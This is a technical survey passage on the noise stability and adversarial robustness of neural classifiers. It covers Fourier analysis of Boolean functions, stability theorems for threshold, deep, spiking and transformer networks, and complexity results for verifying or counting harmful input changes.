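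| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Stability rate, small noise | Stability rate, noise four times larger | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| With chosen changes | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Supporters of stability rates can correctly reply that a rate of 97.6 percent under noise covers only random changes. That answers the objection where attacks are implausible, but not for a developer who can't rule them out, because even an extremely high stability rate gives little information about how close the nearest error is.

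Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate the error rate under random noise to the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values causes an error 1 percent of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the image, while the typical noise vector has length 5.54. By the same formula, cutting the error rate to one in a billion would increase the distance to the nearest error only to 0.60. The relationship held approximately for most of the images they tested on trained networks.

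Ford and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness should improve together. The table supports this in only one direction. Training with chosen changes improved both kinds, though it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, while training with random noise gave the network no protection against the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at stability rates.

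That point concerns training, and what to prove about the finished network is a separate question. Even after training with chosen changes, the attack succeeded on about 45 percent of the images that the network had classified correctly. No worst-case certificate against changes of that size can exist for those images, yet the average stability rate under small noise was 99.6 percent. If random noise is the only threat, requiring worst-case proofs would mean rejecting many predictions that are very unlikely to change.

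Changes can also be partly random and partly chosen. For instance, an attacker might gain access to a random subset of sensors and then choose what they report. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed a similar mixture, in which an adversary picks the worst change within a limited, randomly chosen set of directions. The resulting bounds depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves, and they move from the random case to the worst case as the number of available directions grows. In the sensor example, a stability rate that treats both the positions and the values of the changes as random would be too optimistic, while a certificate that lets the attacker choose both could be stricter than necessary.

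## Noise sensitivity: average stability over all inputs

Since the 1990s, mathematicians have studied random flips in functions that take n bits and return one. Their main measure averages over all 2ⁿ inputs. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm introduced it in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* (1999). The noise sensitivity of a function f at flip rate q is

NS_q(f) = Pr( f(x) ≠ f(y) )

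Here x is a uniformly random input, and y is a copy of x with each bit flipped independently with probability q. Noise sensitivity is the violation rate under these flips, averaged equally over all inputs. A two-class network with binary inputs is a Boolean function, so the theory applies to it directly.

### Writing a function as a sum of parities

The algebra is easier if the two bit values are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The parity of a set S of coordinates is then just their product, χ_S(x), and the empty set gives the constant 1. Every function on n bits is a weighted sum of these 2ⁿ products, called its Fourier expansion:

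f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

To see why, we pick an input a and multiply together the n factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. The result is 1 at x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying it by f(a) and summing over all a gives f. Expanding the brackets then leaves only products of distinct coordinates.

The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients. The product of two different parities is a non-constant parity, which averages to zero over all inputs. So if we multiply f by χ_S and take the average, every term but one vanishes, and f̂(S) = E[f(x)χ_S(x)]. For the same reason, the squared coefficients add up to the average of f², which is 1, so we can think of f̂(S)² as the share of the function's weight on S. The degree of the term f̂(S)χ_S is the size of S.

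For a majority vote of three, the expansion is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃

With three +1s this gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and with two it gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The weight is 3/4 at degree one and 1/4 at degree three.

### The formula for noise sensitivity

The product f(x)f(y) is +1 if the two outputs agree and −1 if they differ, so its average is 1 − 2NS_q(f). Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, call this average the stability of f. Replacing both f(x) and f(y) with their expansions gives one term for each pair of sets S and T:

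- If S and T differ, some coordinate belongs to only one of them. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the other factors are, so the term averages to zero.
- If S and T are the same, the term is a product of |S| independent factors xᵢyᵢ. Each is +1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q, so it averages 1 − 2q.

This leaves

NS_q(f) = ½ − ½ Σ_S (1 − 2q)^|S| f̂(S)²

For the majority of three at q = 0.1, the sum is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.728, so the noise sensitivity is 0.136. Jin and colleagues use a related expansion for masking features instead of flipping them.

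| Function | Share of weight at degree one | Noise sensitivity, q = 0.01 | Noise sensitivity, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one coordinate | 100% | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Majority of 3 | 75% | 0.015 | 0.136 |
| Majority of 9 | 67% | 0.024 | 0.176 |
| Majority of very many | 64% | 0.064 | 0.205 |
| Parity of 9 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.433 |

Noise shrinks high-degree terms the most, which is why parity is so sensitive to noise. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) notes that, among functions that output each label equally often, those that copy one input coordinate are the most stable.

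That paper also describes a theorem called Majority is Stablest. Under this theorem, a balanced function in which no single coordinate has much influence on the output can't be noticeably more stable than a large majority vote, whose noise sensitivity approaches arccos(1 − 2q)/π. This limits what anyone can certify, because if a balanced network depends only a little on each of many bits, flipping 10 percent of them must change its label at least about 20 percent of the time, averaged over uniform inputs.

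### Single threshold units

A threshold unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed number. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proved that for any such unit

NS_q(f) ≤ 2√q

whatever the number of inputs, the weights and the threshold. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had earlier proved a bound proportional to q^(1/4). For small q, the constant 2 in Peres's theorem falls to √(2/π), or about 0.80. At a 1 percent flip rate, the simple bound is 0.2 and the sharper one about 0.08.

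The case q = 1/100 shows where the square root comes from. Suppose we assign each coordinate at random to one of 100 groups, then flip every coordinate in one randomly chosen group. Each coordinate then flips independently with probability 1/100. We can treat each group as a single bit that either reverses its members or leaves them unchanged, and the unit is still a threshold unit in these 100 new bits. For such a unit, on average at most about 8 of the 100 single flips change the output, so flipping a randomly chosen group changes it with probability at most about 8 percent. With m groups, the bound of 8 becomes roughly √(2m/π).

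A majority vote over many inputs has a constant of 2/π, or about 0.64, so Peres's bound is at most about 25 percent too high for it. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that majority is the least stable threshold unit for any odd number of inputs. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) listed the conjecture as open, but *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (2022) cites a counterexample that Jain published in 2017.

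### Deep networks with random weights

Stacking threshold units in layers can destroy this stability. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied what happens as the number of inputs n grows in networks whose units have no biases and output only the sign of a weighted sum. A family of functions is *noise stable* if its noise sensitivity goes to zero as q does, at a rate that doesn't depend on n. It is *noise sensitive* if, at every fixed q, the outputs before and after the flips become uncorrelated as n grows. Majority is noise stable and parity is noise sensitive.

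In their first model, every layer has n units and all the weights are independent Gaussians. If two inputs differ in a fraction v of their coordinates, a unit in the next layer gives different outputs with probability

g(v) = (2/π) arctan √( v/(1 − v) )

This is the same as the limit for a large majority vote. In a wide network, g(v) is also very nearly the fraction of units that differ in the next layer, so we can apply the formula layer by layer. If 1 percent of the inputs differ, then 6 percent of the units differ after one layer, 16 percent after two, 26 percent after three and 40 percent after five. The fraction then approaches 50 percent, the level expected if the two copies of the network were unrelated.

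Jonasson and colleagues proved that such networks are noise sensitive if their depth grows with n, however slowly. With bounded depth, they are noise stable if the function that turns the last layer into a label is also noise stable. But "stable" here describes the limit of very small q. To keep the difference below 1 percent after three layers, q must be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The result for growing depth also holds at individual inputs, provided that reversing all the bits in the network's last layer reverses the label. For any fixed input and any number of flips k from 1 to n − 1, if the network is deep enough, close to half of all choices of k flips change the label, even when k = 1, with probability approaching 1 over the random weights.

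The random ReLU networks of De Palma and colleagues behaved very differently, keeping their label for about n/3 random flips on average. A tiny change that moves a unit's sum across zero flips the output of a sign unit but barely changes the output of a ReLU. Jonasson and colleagues leave open what happens with ReLUs in their setting.

Training makes weights depend on each other, so the second model gives a correlation ρ to the weights that carry the same value to different units. The network is noise stable if ρ is above 1 − log log n/(18 log n), which makes the units in a layer near-copies of each other. It is noise sensitive if it is deep enough and ρ stays above some positive constant but below 1 − 4(log log n)³/log n, under similar conditions on the last step. Both results concern extremely large n, and with a million inputs no positive ρ falls in the second range.

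The third model is a simple convolutional network in which each unit takes the majority of three neighbouring values in the layer below. The stride is the distance between the centres of neighbouring groups. The network is noise stable with stride 1 and noise sensitive with stride 2.

With stride 1, two equal neighbours keep their value in every later layer, because together they form the majority in both of their windows. The final output equals the value of the equal pair closest to the centre of the input. For a random input, that pair includes the central bit with probability 3/4, so the output usually equals that bit. The network's noise sensitivity at q = 0.01 is at most 3.6 percent for any n, but only because its output depends on very little of the input.

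With stride 3 the groups don't overlap, so we can apply the majority-of-three formula layer by layer. A 1 percent flip rate becomes 1.5 percent after one layer and 26 percent after ten. The proof for stride 2 is harder because neighbouring groups share an input.

### Spiking networks

*Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) proves a positive result for networks whose units build up charge over T time steps. A unit spikes when its charge passes a threshold, and the charge then drops. The label is the class whose output unit spikes most often.

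With random Gaussian weights and wide layers, such a network usually keeps its label when up to about √n of its n inputs change. That is 28 out of 784 inputs, or 3.6 percent, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover changing a fixed fraction of the inputs, such as 10 percent, when n is large.

The bound is also weak for networks with more than one layer. For a network with L layers, the bound raises the changed fraction to the power 1/2^(2L+1). With three layers, that power is 1/128, so changing 28 of 784 inputs gives a factor of 0.97, which the bound multiplies by T⁴ and several other terms. In simulations of five-layer networks, the bound overestimated the effect of depth.

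Araya and colleagues also trained three-layer spiking networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and flipped random inputs in real test images, 100 times per image. Training made the labels more stable than with random weights, though the improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10. This evidence is useful, but it comes from sampling, and the theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

### Transformers

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) applied these ideas to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier work on transformers often used average sensitivity, which for a function on bits is the average number of single flips that change the output. In Fourier terms, it is the sum of |S| f̂(S)². A small amount of high-degree weight can dominate this sum. For example, 1 percent of the weight at degree 256 adds 2.56 to it. Noise stability avoids this because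 it multiplies the weight at degree k by ρᵏ, which is never more than 1.

Haris and colleagues give two reasons for the switch. Average sensitivity has no natural counterpart for real-valued inputs, such as the vectors that represent tokens in a language model, and it doesn't explain why these models depend mainly on a few tokens. For sequences of 256 tokens, a theorem based on average sensitivity allows up to 1,024 influential tokens, which is more than the sequence contains. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the influences add up to the total, and so no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of it in any model.

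Noise stability, proposed as a replacement for average sensitivity, is the average of f(X)f(Y), where X is a Gaussian input and Y is X mixed with fresh Gaussian noise so that the two have correlation ρ. The noise changes every number in the input a little, so the changed fraction is 1. High noise stability proves that little of the function's weight is at high degrees. For RoBERTa, the upper bound on the weight at degree 15 and above was 0.19 using average sensitivity and 0.02 using noise stability.

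Haris and colleagues then worked out the noise stability of single layers:

- For a ReLU, it is (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/(2π).
- An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, using a matrix to decide the weights. If that matrix is the identity and the vectors are very long, each token ends up using only itself, and the stability is proportional to ρ.
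- If the matrix is random, each token ends up copying one randomly selected token. The stability is then proportional to ρ times the probability that the noise leaves this selection unchanged.

These numbers are not probabilities of keeping a label. The ReLU formula gives ½ even without noise (ρ = 1), because a ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero. A drop from one layer to the next can therefore mean that the outputs got smaller, even if they agree as much as before. An approximation that extended the formulas to deep transformers predicted that stability would level off above zero, but in simulations stability fell to zero whenever the layers shrank their values.

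The practical part of the paper is a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes differences between the model's class probabilities for a sequence and for a copy with some tokens replaced at random. On addition modulo 113, with a 37.5 percent chance of redrawing each token, it cut the training needed from about 4,500 to 3,300 iterations, or 27 percent. On a parity task with noisy labels, the reduction was about 35 percent. With the regularizer, a small language model reached 70 percent accuracy on WikiText-2 after 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, but it had a vocabulary of only 500 tokens and only 1,000 training examples.

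A network can be too stable for the function it has to learn. The parity of three bits has a stability of only 1/8 at ρ = ½, so a network that learns it correctly must have the same low stability. In the parity experiments without the regularizer, the transformer started out too stable, and its stability began to fall well before its validation error did.

### From an average to a certificate

As the majority vote of nine showed, the average over all inputs can be far from the rate at a particular input, and with hundreds of bits the gap can be very large. For example, a function of 784 bits could return their parity if fewer than 30 percent of them are ones, and 1 otherwise. Its noise sensitivity is below 10⁻²⁶ because uniformly random inputs almost never have so few ones. But a typical black-and-white image of a handwritten digit is mostly background, with fewer than 30 percent ones, and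 flipping each of its pixels with probability 0.01 changes the output half the time.

The theorems about random weights have a different weakness, which is that they may not apply to a trained network. In the fully connected model of Jonasson and colleagues, the probability that two inputs get different labels depends only on how many coordinates differ, so it doesn't matter whether the inputs are realistic. But that probability is over the random draw of the weights. Training produces one unusual set of weights, and a statement that holds for 99.9 percent of random networks could be false for that set.

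Peres's theorem holds for all weights, so it applies to any trained network that is a single threshold unit. It also gives a bound for deeper networks whose first layer has m threshold units. The label can change only if at least one of those units changes, so the noise sensitivity is at most 2m√q, whatever the later layers compute. With 10 units in the first layer and q = 0.0001, the bound is 0.2. With 100 units it is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The argument fails for ReLU units because almost any flip changes their output a little.

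Average sensitivity gives another bound that holds for any fixed network with binary inputs. Since 1 − (1 − 2q)ᵏ is at most 2qk, the Fourier formula implies that noise sensitivity is at most q times average sensitivity. For the majority of nine at q = 0.1, this bound is 0.246, while the true value is 0.176. The bound of Gopalan and colleagues also holds for any fixed function and, unlike this one, covers every input separately. But using it requires knowing the largest number of influential coordinates at any of the 2ⁿ inputs, which is hard to find for a large network.

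Haris and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the stability of one transformer attention layer from its weights. Each bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the vector length. With vectors of length 128, inputs no larger than 1 and both weight norms as small as 0.1, that factor is about 10²⁸⁴, so the bounds are useless in practice.

The Fourier formula is exact for any network with binary inputs, trained or not, but computing it requires the network's output at all 2ⁿ settings of its n inputs. This takes about a million runs for 20 inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. Random sampling can estimate the average for a network of any size, but the resulting certificate is statistical. Sampling also allows inputs to be drawn from real data, which avoids the problem with uniform inputs.

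## Why such proofs are hard to compute

Testing every possible change to n binary inputs takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, and so does using the Fourier formula. Some networks, such as the majority vote, allow a shortcut. Complexity theory studies whether any fast method works for every network. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time.

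For nearly every question about stability, experts expect that no efficient method exists. The difficulty depends on whether the task is to find one harmful change, count all harmful changes, or compare the share of changes that are harmful with a limit.

### Finding one harmful change

Suppose we want to know whether any permitted change to an input x alters the label. If one does, the altered input is a short proof that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it by running the network once. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding such a proof may take far longer than checking it.

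Real-valued inputs need a different proof, because a harmful input might have too many digits to write down. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, uses a list of which ReLUs return zero and which pass their value through, and the output condition that fails. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a matching input exists.

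Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that it is in NP and that we can translate every other question in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore prove that P = NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the hardness results about analysing a given network all depend on unproved assumptions of this kind.

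A worst-case certificate proves that no permitted change alters the label. The question "is the label stable under every permitted change?" is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. If every stable network had a short certificate that a program could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be equal, which experts doubt. Some stable networks therefore probably don't have such a certificate.

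*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four units wide with a fixed margin between the outputs in the "yes" and "no" cases. Without the ReLUs, the problem becomes easier, and Wurm shows that it is in P for purely linear networks.

The difficulty of the proof depends as much on the rule for changing the inputs as on the network. With n binary inputs and at most two flips, the number of cases grows like n², so checking them all takes polynomial time, as it does for any fixed number of flips. But if the rule allows a fixed fraction of the inputs to change, the number of flips grows with n, and the number of cases grows exponentially.

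Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks whose units output only +1 or −1, with a rectangular window covering part of the input image. Deciding whether some window position and some set of pixel values changes the label is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take any value, but the problem is in P if all the covered pixels must have the same colour.

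Each unit in the first layer compares a linear function of the colour c with zero, so it switches at most once as c increases. With N such units, the possible colours fall into at most N + 1 ranges. The output is constant within each range, so it is enough to test one colour per range. A 5-by-5 window has 576 possible positions on a 28-by-28 image, so with 1,000 first-layer units, testing them all takes at most 576,576 runs. If c is random with a known distribution, adding up the probabilities of the ranges that keep the label gives the exact stability rate for each window position.

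### Turning a formula into a network

The standard way to prove a problem hard is to show that it contains another hard problem. Here the other problem is about logical formulas such as

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

Each variable is true (1) or false (0). The parts in brackets are clauses, and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Of the eight assignments, 000 makes the first clause false, and 110 and 111 make the second false, so the other five satisfy the formula.

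Huang and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its terms), which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the m clause values and compares the total with m − 0.5, so it returns label 1 only if all the clauses are true.

Their proof measures how often label 1 appears, whatever label the network gives to the original input. For a stability rate, we need to know the original label. One extra input p, used as a switch, is enough to fix it:

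```
y1 = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2 - x3)
y2 = 1 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
F  = y1 + y2 + p - 2.5        label 1 if F > 0, otherwise label 0
```

We start with x₁, x₂, x₃ and p all set to 0. The label is 0, because F can't be positive when p is 0. Then we flip each input with probability 1/2, which makes every input a fair coin toss. The label changes exactly when p becomes 1 and the new values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy the formula. The violation rate is therefore half the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. In the example, the violation rate is 5/16 and the stability rate is 11/16.

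| Question about the network | Same question about the formula | Answer here | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any change alter the label? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | Yes | NP-complete |
| How many changes do? | How many assignments satisfy it? | 5 | #P-complete |
| Is the stability rate at least 3/4? | Do at most half of the assignments satisfy it? | No | PP-complete |

The same construction works for every formula. A formula with m clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs, and writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the formula. A fast method for answering any of the network questions would therefore also quickly answer the matching question about formulas.

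The construction uses a flip rate of 1/2, which is far above most fault rates, but the exact question is just as hard at 1 percent. To lower the rate, we can replace each variable with the parity of a block of inputs. If the block is long, its parity changes almost exactly half the time, even when each input rarely flips. For a formula with 100 variables and a flip rate of 1 percent, blocks of about 3,700 inputs make the difference from one half too small to affect the answer, as long as we adjust the threshold slightly.

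The inputs are also binary. If they could be any real numbers, setting x and z to ½ would make all four clauses (x or z), (not x or z), (x or not z) and (not x or not z) count as true, although no true-or-false assignment satisfies all four. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) avoids this problem by using two hidden layers and counting ½ as neither true nor false. No real input then scores higher than the binary input it rounds to, so real values can't make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

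### Counting, and comparing with a threshold

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems. An NP problem is to decide whether a short proof exists, and the matching #P problem is to count how many exist. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a property of a network is #P-complete. This doesn't follow automatically from the result of Katz and colleagues, because a translation between problems can keep the yes-or-no answer but change the number of solutions. Marzari and colleagues showed that the translation from formulas matches each satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input.

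The same difficulty arises in other kinds of network. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) had already proved that counting is #P-hard (at least as hard as every problem in #P) for networks with binary weights and step activations. For real-valued inputs, the count becomes a volume, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is also #P-hard.

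A certificate only needs to show that the stability rate is above a threshold, which sounds easier than finding its exact value. The class for this is PP, for probabilistic polynomial time. It contains the yes-or-no questions that some fast, coin-tossing program answers correctly more than half the time. Huang and colleagues proved that the threshold question is PP-complete. To show that it belongs to PP, they use a program that starts by tossing a coin:

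- On heads, it runs the network on one randomly altered input and answers "yes" if the label stays the same.
- On tails, it ignores the network and answers "yes" with probability ε.

The program answers "yes" with probability (s(x) + ε)/2, which is above one half exactly when s(x) is above 1 − ε. (The full proof lowers ε slightly to deal with ties.) But the program may be right only slightly more than half the time. With 100 binary inputs, the stability rate can exceed the threshold by as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and detecting the difference would then take more than 10⁶⁰ repetitions.

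Replacing the count with a threshold question reduces the complexity only a little, though Huang and colleagues present it as a reduction. If we could answer the threshold question for any ε, each answer would halve the range of possible counts, and 101 answers would give the exact count for a network with 100 binary inputs.

The difficulty can depend more on the kind of formula than on the kind of question. According to *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021), a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula if no clause has more than three terms. This is partly because each such clause rules out at least an eighth of all assignments, so if six clauses have no variables in common, at most (7/8)⁶, or about 45 percent, of assignments can satisfy the formula. If no six such clauses exist, there is a group of at most 15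 variables such that every clause contains at least one of them, and setting those variables leaves much simpler formulas. The proof of PP-completeness therefore needs longer clauses, although exact counting is #P-complete even with three terms per clause.

PP contains NP, so a fast method for the threshold question would prove that P = NP. But even if P = NP, there might still be no fast way to answer questions about exact probabilities.

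### Leaving a gap around the threshold

In practice, it does not matter whether a stability rate is 0.95 or lower by 10⁻³⁰. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, therefore studied a version of the problem with a gap. The answer must be "yes" if the rate is at least 1 − ε and "no" if it is below 1 − ε − γ. Either answer is acceptable for rates in between.

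We can solve this version by sampling. We run the network on randomly altered copies of the input and answer "yes" if the share that keep the original label is above the middle of the gap. For a gap of 0.1, 220 runs give the right answer with probability at least 2/3, however many inputs the network has.

This puts the gap version in BPP, the class of problems for which some fast randomized program is right with probability at least 2/3 in every case. Unlike in PP, the margin above one half is fixed, so we can make errors as rare as we like by repeating the program and taking a majority vote. The threshold question is therefore hard only because of rates extremely close to the threshold. However, sampling can't remove the chance of error altogether.

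A deterministic program would remove the chance of error that comes from random sampling, but finding one that works for every network is as hard as settling whether P = BPP, a famous open problem. For any fixed yes-or-no question, we can write a fast randomized program that answers it as a logic circuit whose inputs are the program's coin tosses. ReLUs can reproduce this circuit on binary inputs, since "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1) and "not a" is 1 − a. This gives a network whose label is the program's answer.

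Suppose a fast deterministic method could estimate the stability rate of any network to within 0.1. We could apply it to a network that computes a randomized program's answer, with the program's coin tosses as inputs. Running the network once on any input gives a label, and the stability rate there is how often random tosses produce the same label. An estimate within 0.1 is enough to distinguish a program that outputs "yes" at least two thirds of the time from one that does so at most one third of the time, so we could replace every randomized program of this kind with a deterministic one.

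Complexity theorists call this task estimating a circuit's acceptance probability. Many expect that a fast deterministic method exists, because its existence would follow from plausible assumptions about problems that need very large circuits. The difficulty applies only to methods that must give a good estimate for every network. Other methods can still prove useful bounds for some networks and give wide ones for the rest.

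### Very small violation rates

Sampling estimates a rate to within a fixed amount, such as 0.01, called the additive error. This is good enough for comparing a stability rate with 0.95, but if the violation rate is one in a billion, an estimate of "between 0 and 0.01" is almost useless. A safety engineer would want a small relative error, such as an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate.

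Relative error is much harder to guarantee. In the network built from a formula, the violation rate is zero if no assignment satisfies the formula and positive otherwise. An estimate within a factor of two must be zero or positive in the same cases, so we could use it to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. An additive estimate can't separate the two cases, because the positive rate can be as small as 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ for a formula with n variables.

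Baluta and colleagues conclude that no fast randomized method can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized program can answer with no wrong "yes" answers, though it may give some wrong "no" answers. Like P = NP, this equality would make every problem in NP much easier than experts expect.

The difficulty of approximating a probability depends on whether the error is additive or relative, which explains why two results in the literature appear to conflict. Wäldchen and colleagues say that sampling often makes it easy to approximate probabilities to within an additive error. Baluta and colleagues say that no efficient scheme, including those based on random sampling, can guarantee a small relative error. When the violation rate is as high as 10 percent, the difference hardly matters, because an additive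 error of 0.01 is then also a small relative error. For a limit of one failure in a billion, an analyst has to run the network billions of times or use a method that examines its structure. Baluta and colleagues take the second approach, with a program that searches for satisfying assignments instead of relying on random sampling.

### Choosing which inputs to protect

We can also ask which inputs most need protection, rather than what happens when given inputs change. Wäldchen and colleagues hold some inputs fixed, set each of the others by a coin toss, and look for the smallest fixed set that keeps the stability rate at or above 1 − ε.

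In the majority vote with seven ones, holding five ones fixed guarantees the label. Holding four fixed gives a rate of 0.97, and three gives 0.89, so the smallest set for a rate of 0.9 has four inputs. This set was easy to find only because the ones are interchangeable. A general network can have a huge number of candidate sets. Adding an input to the set can even lower the rate, as Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*. In the majority vote, holding one of the zeros fixed lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.36.

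Deciding whether a small enough set exists is NP^PP-complete when the required stability rate is at least one half but below 1. NP^PP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that we could check quickly if we had instant answers to PP questions. Here the proof is the set, and checking it means comparing its stability rate with the required rate, which Izza and colleagues show is PP-hard on its own. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that ReLU networks of moderate size and constant depth are enough for the NP^PP result.

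With a gap around the threshold, each set is easy to check by sampling, but there are too many sets to check them all. Even with the gap, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. Holding all n inputs fixed always works and gives a set at most n times as large as the smallest, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better than this trivial answer.

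The proof uses a function that outputs 1 if a formula is true or if a long block of extra inputs is all ones. The original input is all ones. Each variable of the formula has its own group of inputs and is true only if they are all 1. Setting a group at random makes its variable almost certainly false, while holding the group fixed makes it true. So if some assignment satisfies the formula, holding a few groups fixed is enough to keep the output stable. If none does, we have to hold nearly all of the long block fixed. The block can be so much longer than the groups that even a rough approximation of the smallest set of inputs we must hold fixed would distinguish the two cases.

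The search is easier for simpler classifiers. For decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to its features, Izza and colleagues showed that the smallest-set problem is only in NP. They also found a polynomial-time method for a relaxed version, which looks for a set from which no single feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, instead of the smallest set overall.

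### Are trained networks hard cases?

Hardness results apply to the worst case among networks of each size, and the proofs use networks whose weights encode logic problems. A network trained to recognise digits could be much easier to analyse. Wäldchen and colleagues make this point about their own theorems, noting that people regularly solve instances of optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general.

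For worst-case certificates, verifier results partly support the objection. α,β-CROWN settled about 95 percent of Kaulen's stability questions, but only on classifiers trained to be easy to certify. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* notes that complete verifiers still rely on branch and bound, which can take exponential time, while incomplete verifiers use polynomial-time approximations. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify.

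Tools for counting and for computing probabilities have so far worked on smaller networks. Baluta and colleagues' tool solved 97.1 percent of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. The problems came from 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. That is a good result for a #P-hard problem, but the networks were tiny by current standards. Marzari and colleagues found that their exact counting method did not scale even to moderately large networks. *BaB-prob* (2025) reports that three verifiers designed to be sound and complete for threshold questions under Gaussian noise matched the known answers in a test on toy networks.

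This order fits the theory, since counting harmful changes is at least as hard as finding one. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because far more people have worked on worst-case verifiers.

Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian showing that verification can stay hard even after adding a little random noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network. No sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average over these noisy networks, unless fast randomized programs can solve every problem in NP. But the result concerns networks that encode logic puzzles, with noise added, so it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. The hardness results explain why no tool is guaranteed to finish quickly on every network, but we have to run a tool on a particular trained network to find out whether it will finish.

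### Stable networks that training can't find

All the limits so far apply to analyzing a network that already exists. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, proved limits on obtaining a stable network. Their theorems don't assume P ≠ NP and hold however much computing time is available.

In one constructed family of classification tasks, the correct label depends only on the first coordinate, but alternates faster and faster as that coordinate approaches zero. In the data, the label can also be read from the second coordinate, which has a tiny positive value for points with label 1 and is zero for points with label 0. A small network can classify all the data correctly by using the second coordinate, but setting the tiny value to zero then changes its output, even though the correct label is still 1. A network that uses the first coordinate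 can be stable, but it needs enough ReLUs to follow every alternation.

According to the theorem, for any fixed network architecture and a large enough dataset, some network with that architecture very probably classifies all the training and test data correctly. But every network with that architecture, including the accurate one, gives wrong answers after tiny changes to at most two coordinates of some data points. A network whose size depends on the data can be both accurate and stable.

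The number of data points the theorem requires grows as the 3/2 power of the product of the hidden-layer widths, each increased by one. This is about a million for two hidden layers of 100 units and about 10³⁰ for ten such layers, in both cases multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to deep networks trained on datasets of realistic size. It also concerns specially constructed tasks, and there is no evidence that ordinary image or sensor data resemble them.

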